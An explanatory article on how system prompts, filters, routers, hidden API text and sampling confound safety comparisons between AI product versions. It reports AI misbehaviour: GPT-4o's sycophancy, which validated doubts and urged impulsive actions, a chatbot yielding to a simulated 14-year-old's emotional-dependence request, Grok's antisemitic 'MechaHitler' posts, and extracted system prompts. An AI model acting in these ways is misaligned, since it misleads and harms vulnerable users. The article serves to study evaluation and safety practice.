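# Chat apps, APIs and the hidden layers in safety comparisons of AI model versions

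## What a product name covers

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are names of products. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Strictly speaking, the model is only this network, defined by its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Two copies with the same weights are the same model. The company also runs other software around the model. Some of it adds hidden instructions to the user's message, some screens messages and answers for dangerous content, and some decides which of several models will answer. Each of these parts is a layer that the company can change without changing the others.

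Researchers, journalists and regulators often want to know whether a new version of a product is safer than the last one. In a cross-version study, researchers put the same questions to successive versions, or to one product at different times, and compare the answers. They usually report the result under the product's name, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". The name alone doesn't show which layer produced the difference, or whether the model had changed at all.

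### One message through a chat app

Suppose someone opens a chat app, meaning an AI company's consumer website or mobile app, and asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The person asking could be a worried parent or someone with bad intentions.

The message may first go through an input filter, which is a classifier, a separate piece of software that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it described the classifiers as separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and keep the main model from responding. A filter can let the message through, block it, or send it to a different model.

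The next layer is the router, software that decides which model answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in its 2025 safety report on GPT-5 that its router keeps learning from signals such as users switching models by hand. It also wrote that a "mini" version of each model takes over once a user reaches a usage limit. A heavy user could therefore get answers from different models on the same day.

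The app then assembles the text that the chosen model will receive, and the user's message may be a small part of it. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually doesn't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, which provides up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as treating topics factually. The app may also add memory from earlier chats (that the user has a toddler, for example) and the results of a web search. Search and file reading are tools, functions outside the model whose output is added to the model's text. The model receives all of this as one sequence and continues it.

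The model answers by continuing the text it receives. If the model itself declines, that is a refusal. An output filter may then check what the model wrote. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a test of four chatbots by researchers at McGill University, lists what the app can do at this stage: filter the answer, stop it halfway, block it, or insert a crisis line number if the conversation touches on self-harm. The result appears on the user's screen.

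Real systems follow this order only loosely. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. It also describes automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Safeguards can also depend on the user, as when ChatGPT applies extra limits on sexual content and gore to users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18.

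### The same message through an API

An API, or application programming interface, lets programs send text to a model and get text back. A researcher with thousands of test questions will normally write a script that uses one, and most benchmarks run this way. The script sends the sentence about cleaners with a model's name and some settings.

An API request skips several of the chat app's steps. It does not include the app's system prompt, and Anthropic's revisions to that prompt do not apply to the API. Some company instructions can still apply. For example, OpenAI puts a policy on asking users for confirmation in the system message for both ChatGPT and the API. Each request is processed without the earlier conversation unless the developer of the calling program adds it. Search runs only if the developer turns it on. A router is normally unnecessary because the request names the model.

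API requests may well still pass through filters. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* covers several recent Claude models whose safety classifiers can decline an API request. The program then receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". This label can be confusing because a filter made the decision, not the model. If the filter blocked the request before any output, the response contains no text. A script that counts refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" would then find an empty string, and its author would have to decide how to count it.

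What happens after a block also depends on the route. In Claude's apps, most blocked Fable requests go by default to an Opus model, from a less capable line of Claude models, and the app notifies the user. Through the API, this fallback is off until the developer configures it. The developer can accept Anthropic's recommended substitute or name up to three models to try in order. The same borderline question about a virus can therefore get a full answer from Opus in the app but an empty response through the API.

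The developer supplies most of the rest: a system prompt, tools, the conversation history and, on some models, the sampling settings. A companion app or a bank's help desk built on an API is therefore another product with its own layers.

There is also more than one API. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer access to the same models, and brokers pass requests on to whoever is hosting them. A study's access route, meaning the way it reached the model, can matter even when the model itself hasn't changed. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its own apps and on its own API. The cloud companies were to follow later, and until they did, the same model had different filters depending on the access route.

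### Snapshots and aliases

The model name in an API request identifies a fixed version only if it refers to a snapshot, which is a dated release of a model that doesn't change. If the name is an alias, the developer can point it at a new snapshot at any time.

The spelling of a model name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 follows the same pattern but refers to a fixed snapshot, because the convention changed between the two releases.

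The model behind a name can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots behind the alias chat-latest on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The alias's description also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model for users on the paid Plus and Pro plans in August. Anyone who queried chat-latest in June and again in August was probably comparing two different kinds of model. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on May 28, 2026 without changing its name.

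Even a true snapshot does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name but warns that the systems around them, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and slightly alter behaviour. The effect may have been larger in September 2026, when OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for two GPT-6 models and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

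### Why the same question gets different answers

Suppose that every layer stays put. The same question can still produce different answers, because the model does not compute a single reply. It computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This is sampling. The drawn token joins the text and the process repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours the top scores. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

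pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can open its answer to a risky question with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal, with score 2, and one that begins a helpful answer, with score 1. It will open with the refusal 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at temperature 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches 0. The opening matters a good deal because safety training mainly shapes the first words of a response, according to earlier research that Steel and colleagues cite. If a researcher asks the same model this question at temperature 1 once in spring and once in autumn, there is about a 39 per cent chance that random sampling alone will make one answer open as a refusal and the other not.

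Answers to the same question vary enough between runs to be a concern. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions on bias and safety to ChatGPT's app and OpenAI's API, each with and without web search. They asked every question three times in each condition and left the API at its default temperature of 1.0. The three answers were not all the same for 6 to 21 per cent of the questions, depending on the condition. Only six of the 4,812 responses were outright refusals. These came from four questions, three of which were refused in only one of the three runs. The app's answers differed from the API's more often than either's answers differed between runs, so chance does not explain the whole gap between them.

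The standard way to make a model's answers repeatable is to set the temperature to 0, which OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* still recommends. This reduces variation but doesn't guarantee identical answers. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a blog post on the unreliability of prompting, attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the chips' arithmetic, changes in the order in which machines combine partial results, and near-ties between tokens. Several recent models don't allow this setting at all. OpenAI does not accept a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic returns an error if a developer sets one on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. For such models, the only way to distinguish a real change from random variation is to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

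### A name and a date

For any given message, then:

observed behaviour = f(model, system prompt, filters, router, tools, sampling settings)

Researchers who compare model versions usually record a product name and a date. If the behaviour has changed by more than chance would explain, something the name covers has changed too, but readers can't identify it from the name and date alone.

An invented chatbot, Alba, shows how badly comparisons by product name and date can mislead. In January, researchers send it 100 dangerous requests. The model refuses 70 and gives harmful answers to the other 30. An output filter blocks 20 of those answers, and 10 reach the screen. By April, the company has loosened the filter because users complained about blocked homework questions. The filter now blocks only 5 of the 30 harmful answers, and 25 get through. In July, the company adds a stern paragraph to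 the system prompt. The model refuses 90 requests, the filter blocks 5 of the 10 harmful answers, and 5 get through. Judged by name and date, Alba became two and a half times as dangerous by April and then five times safer by July, although its weights never changed. A second team, testing the model through an API without the system prompt or the filter, would have counted about 30 harmful answers each time.

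Something similar happened to a real product in 2026, though the reported problems were with the quality of its work, not its safety. In March and April, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. And a new line in the system prompt, meant to keep answers short, lowered performance by 3 per cent on one of the company's tests. The API was unaffected, so a researcher testing there would have found nothing wrong. Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.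 An outside team with less access would presumably have had more difficulty.

### Product and model as objects of study

It is still reasonable to measure the product. People get their advice about cleaners from it, and a filter that stops a harmful answer protects the user whatever the model would have written. Steel and colleagues argue that Canada's proposed online safety law should regulate the deployed product, including the company's choice of which model to serve.

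Testing the model separately from the chat app is also useful. Every program built on a model inherits its tendencies, often without the app's protections, and anyone who wants to know whether a training method worked has to test the model without filters. OpenAI runs its tests for forbidden content without system-level safeguards because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard.

Some safety findings about one product also apply to another built on the same model, but others don't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos, which is available only to approved organisations, has some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. That seems a fair inference about a trained disposition. The same inference would fail for help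 with cyberattacks, because the two products differ only in their safeguards.

An API gets closer to the model than a chat app does, but Steel and colleagues insist that it "is not 'the model'". It is the company's product with the fewest layers added to the model, and companies make different choices about which layers to keep. In their tests, Google's API still ran a child-safety classifier where the others did not, while OpenAI offered its moderation filter to developers as a separate service. Comparing two companies' APIs can therefore mix differences between models with differences between filters, much as comparing their apps would. Researchers can run a model on its own only when its developer has released the weights for download, and even then they have to choose a prompt and a temperature.

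## System prompts and how they change behaviour

Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool". The model processes the system prompt in the same way as the text that follows it, and only the label is different. The software around the model sets these roles, so someone typing into a chat box can't normally write as "system".

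The label has an effect only because of training. A network that just continues text won't necessarily follow the first instruction over the last, so companies train their models to do so. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one method. The researchers took pairs of system prompts and user messages and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system prompt. To earn rewards on these, the model in training had to reject the conflicting part of the message and still help with the rest.

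This training doesn't always work. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to the user's request and so follow unsafe requests that the system prompt forbids. Companies also fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of authority, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026).

### The order of authority

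OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out such a ranking in detail. "Root" rules, such as the ban on helping to create biological or nuclear weapons, rank highest, and nobody can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can supply, rank second. Developer messages, written by whoever built the calling program, rank third, and the user's messages rank fourth. Guidelines rank last. They are defaults that even context can override, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. Text from web pages, files and tools has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

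Suppose a bank builds a help desk on OpenAI's API and tells the model to discuss only banking. If a customer asks for a poem, the model should decline, because the bank's instructions take priority over the customer's. But the model should refuse if the bank's prompt asks for help with a nerve agent.

Most API users' "system prompt" is a developer message in OpenAI's scheme, one rank below OpenAI's own messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, until September 2025 the top level was called "platform", and system messages had the same authority as the rules in it.

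OpenAI aims for its models to follow the ranking, but they don't fully do so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new edition of the document, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and can't cover every situation. Other companies use their own rankings and training examples. There is therefore little reason to expect one prompt to have the same effect on two models, or on two versions of the same model. The effect also depends on how the model behaves without the prompt. For example, an instruction to refuse dangerous requests adds little if the model already refuses nearly all of them.

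### Stricter or more discerning

When a new system prompt makes a model refuse more dangerous requests, the model may have become better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examines which of these happens by keeping the requests fixed and varying only the system prompt. The study used eight types of prompt, including instructions to answer directly where possible, to refuse requests that might enable harm, and to ask a clarifying question when the intent was unclear. Each type came in three degrees of clarity and several wordings. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

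Their method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests more accurately, and a lower c means the model refuses both kinds more readily.

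The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.30 under the "refuse" prompts and 0.55 under the "answer" prompts. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. Clearer prompts also lowered c but had no reliable effect on d′. A model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average in the experiment, would refuse 82 per cent of unsafe requests and 7 per cent of safe ones at a c of 0.30. At a c of 0.55, it would refuse 74 per cent of unsafe requests and 4 per cent of safe ones. A benchmark containing only unsafe requests would show the stricter prompt as a gain in safety and miss the extra refusals of safe requests.

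The prompts also changed what models did when they didn't refuse. With the "clarify" prompts, the share of answers that asked for clarification rose from 32 to 47 per cent. A study that counts such questions as refusals would get a different result from one that doesn't.

Differences between models were larger than differences between prompts on both measures. This is partly to be expected, because the models ranged from one with 4 billion weights to the largest commercial ones. Successive versions of one product may well differ less. The evidence on the commercial models is thin, as Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of them on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the others. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first sorted the answers. When a person checked 105 responses from the commercial models, their labels matched the final ones in 69 per cent of cases.

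### SAFE-Teen

Single requests are a limited test of safety, because much of the harm that worries clinicians develops over a conversation. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Roughly half of the conversations included a system prompt about the user's age.

Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios in which a teenager talks to a chatbot, and the researchers expanded them into 983 variants. For example, two variants begin identically, but the teenager accepts an offer of help in one and turns it down in the other. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. In one conversation, a 14-year-old who has talked to the chatbot every night for ten months asks it to say "I love you". GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, declined repeatedly and then gave in. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each conversation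 against 22 safety criteria. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed that criterion in any of the scenario's variants.

The researchers tested 17 chatbot models through their APIs, one of them at two settings for how much it reasons before answering, which made 18 setups. They tested each setup both without an added system prompt and with one that was the same for every model. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, point to trusted adults and professionals, avoid romantic role-play and discourage emotional dependence. It was the only planned difference between the two conditions.

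Across all the chatbots, the failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. The table shows each model's rate, calculated from Mock and colleagues' combined counts in three risk areas. Rank 1 is the lowest failure rate.

| Model | Reasoning setting | No added prompt | Teen prompt | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 24% | 17% | 2 → 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | 14% | 10% | 1 → 2 |
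| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 31% | 16% | 4 → 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 32% | 14% | 5 → 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Minimal | 40% | 15% | 9 → 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Extra high | 29% | 8% | 3 → 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | High | 52% | 22% | 13 → 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | Extra high | 43% | 20% | 10 → 8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium | 61% | 44% | 16 → 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 62% | 35% | 18 → 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 61% | 31% | 17 → 13 |
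| Qwen 3.8 Max | On | 33% | 17% | 6 → 7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Max | 38% | 26% | 7 → 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Max | 38% | 29% | 8 → 12 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | Default | 49% | 26% | 11 → 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | Default | 52% | 40% | 12 → 16 |
| Kimi K3 | Max | 54% | 32% | 14 → 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | Max | 61% | 41% | 15 → 17 |

The prompt helped every model, but GPT-6.1 Sol improved by only 4 percentage points, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each improved by 30. This is partly because GPT-6.1 Sol already had few failures and so had less room to improve. It may also matter that the researchers derived their prompt from OpenAI's principles for users under 18, which OpenAI's models may have partly learned in training. Room for improvement can't explain all the differences, because MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.5 both failed 52 per cent of the time without the prompt, but with it MiniMax still failed 40 per cent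 of the time and Grok only 22.

The models ranked in broadly the same order with and without the system prompt (the rank correlation is about 0.84), but a different model came first and several moved four or five places. Comparisons between versions changed more. Without the prompt, the three Gemini models are indistinguishable, with failure rates of 61, 62 and 61 per cent. With it, their failure rates fall from 44 to 35 to 31 per cent, which looks like steady progress. The Grok models show the reverse. Grok 4.7 is 9 points better than Grok 4.5 without the prompt but only 2 points better with it, a difference well within chance.

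The change of version may not fully explain these gaps, because the newer model in several pairs also had a higher reasoning setting. Without the prompt, Muse Spark 1.3 failed 40 per cent of the time at minimal reasoning and 29 per cent at extra high. But each model kept its setting when the researchers added the prompt, so the prompt nearly closed the gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, whatever had caused it.

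The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26 to 5 per cent. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent. Nine of the chatbots save their reasoning text, and in 30 per cent of the opening turns that Mock and colleagues checked, this text mentioned a warning sign without treating it as a risk. That may explain the lack of improvement, since an instruction to put safety first doesn't help much with a danger that the model hasn't recognised. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts change willingness more than discernment.

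Persistent teenagers also weakened some rules more than others. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the system prompt and by 9.9 points with it. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but by only 1.6 points with it.

No real teenagers took part, and the automatic scores are uncertain. On answers that both the automatic judge and a majority of clinicians had rated, their agreement was moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect), though the clinicians agreed even less among themselves. The results also don't show how safe the chat apps are for teenagers, because many of the companies' prompts for young users are secret and the researchers wrote an approximation.

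### GPT-4o in April 2025

Researchers running a controlled experiment know when the prompt changed, but ChatGPT users did not know this in April 2025, when the app's main model, GPT-4o, began to flatter people and agree with them too readily, a behaviour called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

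OpenAI traced the change to training. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its pre-launch tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

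The company then changed two layers within about a day of each other.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What a test in ChatGPT would have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Until 23 April | | The earlier model |
| Thursday 24 April | Began the update | The earlier or the updated model, depending on the user |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the update | The updated model, once the rollout had finished |
| 26 and 27 April | Monitored use; revised the system prompt late on Sunday night | The updated model with its launch prompt |
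| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback | The updated model with the revised prompt, then a mixture |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, which took about 24 hours | A mixture, then the earlier model |
| From 30 April | | The earlier model |

A researcher who tested ChatGPT on Sunday afternoon and again early on Monday would have measured the effect of a prompt, but could easily have mistaken it for a new model. One who tested it on 23 April and 2 May might have concluded that nothing had happened. Both would have seen the same model name, GPT-4o. A dated GPT-4o snapshot in the API presumably stayed the same, since OpenAI described the update as one to ChatGPT.

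The system prompt may have contributed to the problem that OpenAI first tried to fix by revising it. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote after the first fix that "we originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The launch prompt, which a user had extracted from the model, included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, but lists both training techniques and system prompts among the things to refine. The company's fuller account of 2 May names only causes in training. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI's accounts don't include how much the revised prompt helped before OpenAI rolled the model back.

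Users could hardly have worked out the sequence from the announcements at the time. The release note of 25 April mentioned "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded, and OpenAI later admitted that its notes had given too little information. It has sometimes been more specific since then. On 22 January 2026, it announced a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality and labelled it a system prompt update in the heading. On 10 February it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time in both ChatGPT and the API.

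### Hidden text in API calls

The company may add its own text even when a tester uses the API without a system prompt, so testing this way may not avoid these problems.

xAI does this for Grok. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, xAI's public collection of prompts includes prefixes that it injects for Grok models served through the API. *Grok API*, a third-party guide, reproduces the wording of one. It gives xAI's core policies the highest precedence, above system messages, which in turn rank above user messages. A researcher who sends Grok a bare question may therefore be testing the model together with a short safety policy.

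OpenAI's *Model Spec* also states that the company may insert system messages into API input, and that developers may not know of their existence or contents. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the date through the API on 15 August 2025, without supplying a system prompt. It answered correctly. Fixed weights can't contain the current date, so something must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden text rather than replacing it.

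Developers have posted what they believe the hidden text to be. One complaint on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, reproduces a GPT-5 message with the current date, the model's training cutoff and advice to avoid heavy formatting because a program might have to process the answer. Another, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, gives text for GPT-5.2 that includes a default answer length of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The extracts' wording may be inexact, but the date is hard to explain without hidden text.

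None of this text is a safety rule, but it can still affect a safety test. For example, a shorter default answer may leave out a warning or a crisis line. The date also changes every day, so the same request sent in January and June gives the model slightly different input. If a test scenario takes place in an earlier year, the mismatch may suggest to the model that the situation is invented.

SAFE-Teen's "no added prompt" condition means only that the researchers added no prompt. If xAI and OpenAI were still inserting text when Mock and colleagues ran their tests, the Grok and GPT baselines already contained company instructions, and those instructions would have taken priority over the researchers' own prompt.

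## What developers publish of their system prompts

In August 2024, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of Claude's web and mobile apps and promised to log its changes to them. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, most companies closely guarded their system prompts as part of their products' "secret sauce".

Anthropic's archive has a page for each model, with a dated entry for each published version of its system prompt. By November 2025, the archive held three entries each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Someone who used the app to test Opus 4 several times that year could therefore have tested the same model under three different prompts.

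The archive covers only the apps, and Anthropic's updates to those prompts don't apply to the API, so a new rule in the archive can't have caused a change in API results. Researchers also can't use the API to test whether the rule works unless they copy the published prompt into each request.

### Gaps in Anthropic's archive

In an older notice, Anthropic described the pages as the place to see updates to its core system prompts. According to the current notice, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses elsewhere, including in chats with web search turned on. A researcher who leaves search on is therefore testing Claude with a prompt that may differ from the published one in unknown ways.

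The archive also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which the model receives along with the core prompt. In April 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who has tracked these prompts for years, asked Claude to list its tools and their descriptions, and it named 23. Anthropic publishes no system prompt for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its desktop app for office work.

These gaps make it hard to tell when Anthropic has dropped a rule. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this. Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about it for *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* and got a detailed procedure for ending conversations in reply. The reply attributed the procedure to a separate block of text that follows the core prompt.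 A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, and Fable 5.1 could have learned such a procedure in training, but this account is consistent with what Anthropic's notice leaves out.

According to an automated summary that Willison set up, the Fable 5.1 prompt also dropped some more important rules, which told the model not to thank users for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. Those rules were meant to discourage emotional dependence, the kind of failure that the added prompt in SAFE-Teen reduced most clearly. Here too, Anthropic may have removed the rules, moved them to an unpublished block, or decided that the new model no longer needed them.

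### From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it also gave Claude's apps a new system prompt. The last published prompt for Opus 4.6 dated from 5 February. Willison (2026) compared the two prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* and found several new safety instructions.

The section on child safety had grown considerably. For example, once Claude has refused a request on child safety grounds, it must now treat every later request in that conversation with extreme caution. Under another new rule, if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should not give specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for diet or exercise, even to help the user set healthier goals. Another new passage allows Claude to decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question and explain why. Willison connects this passage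 to a popular trick in which people push a chatbot into answering "yes" or "no" and share the screenshot.

Suppose a researcher using the app tells both versions about skipped meals and guilt after eating, then asks for a daily calorie target. Opus 4.6 gives a number, but Opus 4.7 doesn't. Training may have made the new model more careful, or the new rule in the system prompt may explain the whole difference. The researcher can't tell which by asking more questions in the app, because the model and the system prompt changed on the same day. A second researcher, using the API without a system prompt, might find no difference between the models and conclude that nothing had improved, even though app users were getting safer answers.

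A model can also improve while the app seems to stay the same. The Opus 4.6 prompt contained a reminder that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without it, the model would deny that he was president, because its knowledge stopped too early. Opus 4.7 has reliable knowledge up to January 2026, and Anthropic removed the reminder. On this question, an API test would presumably have shown a clear improvement between the two models, while an app test would have shown none. Anthropic also removed an instruction to avoid describing actions between asterisks, and Willison presumes this was because the new model no longer did this.

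Anthropic has since changed the prompt again without changing the model. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (Anthropic, 2026), an Indonesian edition of the archive page that keeps the prompts in English, lists versions of the prompt dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November. The table compares the first two on four points. The November version updates the product information but keeps the October safety rules.

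| Subject | 16 April 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General stance | No general rule on when to help | Help by default; decline only where there is a concrete, specific risk of serious harm |
| Weapons | Decline technical details that could enable weapons, however the user frames the request | The same, with conventional weapons named explicitly; also judge the conversation as a whole and stop if small steps add up to a weapon design or attack plan |
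| Medicine for children | No specific rule | Take doses from the product's label; if Claude can't find the label, give no number from memory |
| Unclear requests | Ask first only if the request is unanswerable without the missing details | Try to address the request before asking for clarification |

On 29 October, a parent who asked Opus 4.7 in the app for a toddler's dose of a fever medicine could well have received a number. Two days later, with web search off, the same model should have pointed the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A researcher measuring helpfulness would score the second answer lower and one measuring medical safety might score it higher, but neither could attribute the difference to the model.

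The October changes could raise or lower Claude's overall refusal rate, depending on which requests a benchmark contains. The rules on weapons and children's medicine should make Claude more cautious, while the new general stance should make it refuse fewer requests that are merely edgy or uncomfortable.

Some new refusals reflect caution about copyright more than safety in the usual sense. In early September 2026, Willison found that the Fable 5.1 prompt forbade Claude to reproduce song lyrics or draw well-known characters. The lyrics rule appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. In the prompt's example for characters, a parent wants a fast blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, and Claude should decline because that is Sonic. Researchers who counted all refusals by Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the app could mistake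 this caution for a safer model.

### Three incidents with Grok

Grok is made by xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk, and answers users in public on X, the social network he also controls. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore any source that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

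xAI had no public repository of prompts at the time. Users found the instruction because the company left Grok's prompt open for them to read. (The Future of Life Institute dates the incident to February 2024, which is a year too early.)

In May 2025, Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a staff member had added text on the subject, which xAI quickly disabled. The company then published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub and promised to keep them up to date. Because xAI created the repository in response to the incident, nobody could have caught the faulty instruction there beforehand.

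The third incident, which tested that promise, began over the weekend of 4 July 2025, when xAI changed Grok's public instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that the new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune reported on 8 July that xAI had also instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Musk announced on the Friday that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the chatbot was using that name by the following Tuesday. It also praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

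xAI's own account quoted wording other than the "politically incorrect" line, which readers of the repository could see and could reasonably have blamed. The quoted wording included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found no such text in the history of the published prompts, so either xAI had used a prompt that it never published or the sentence came from some other text that reached the model. He criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

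Some of the trouble that month arose partly outside the system prompt. Grok 4, then new, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered. When users asked for its last name, it searched the web and, according to xAI, found the "MechaHitler" meme. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the prompt again to require that answers come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

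The repository has also never covered everything. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed its contents as prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 on the web and on X, the bot that replies to posts on X, a feature that explains posts, and API requests. The list doesn't include Grok's personas, which are characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website accidentally revealed the personas' prompts. One instructed the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. A test of misinformation would presumably give very different results with this persona than with the default Grok.

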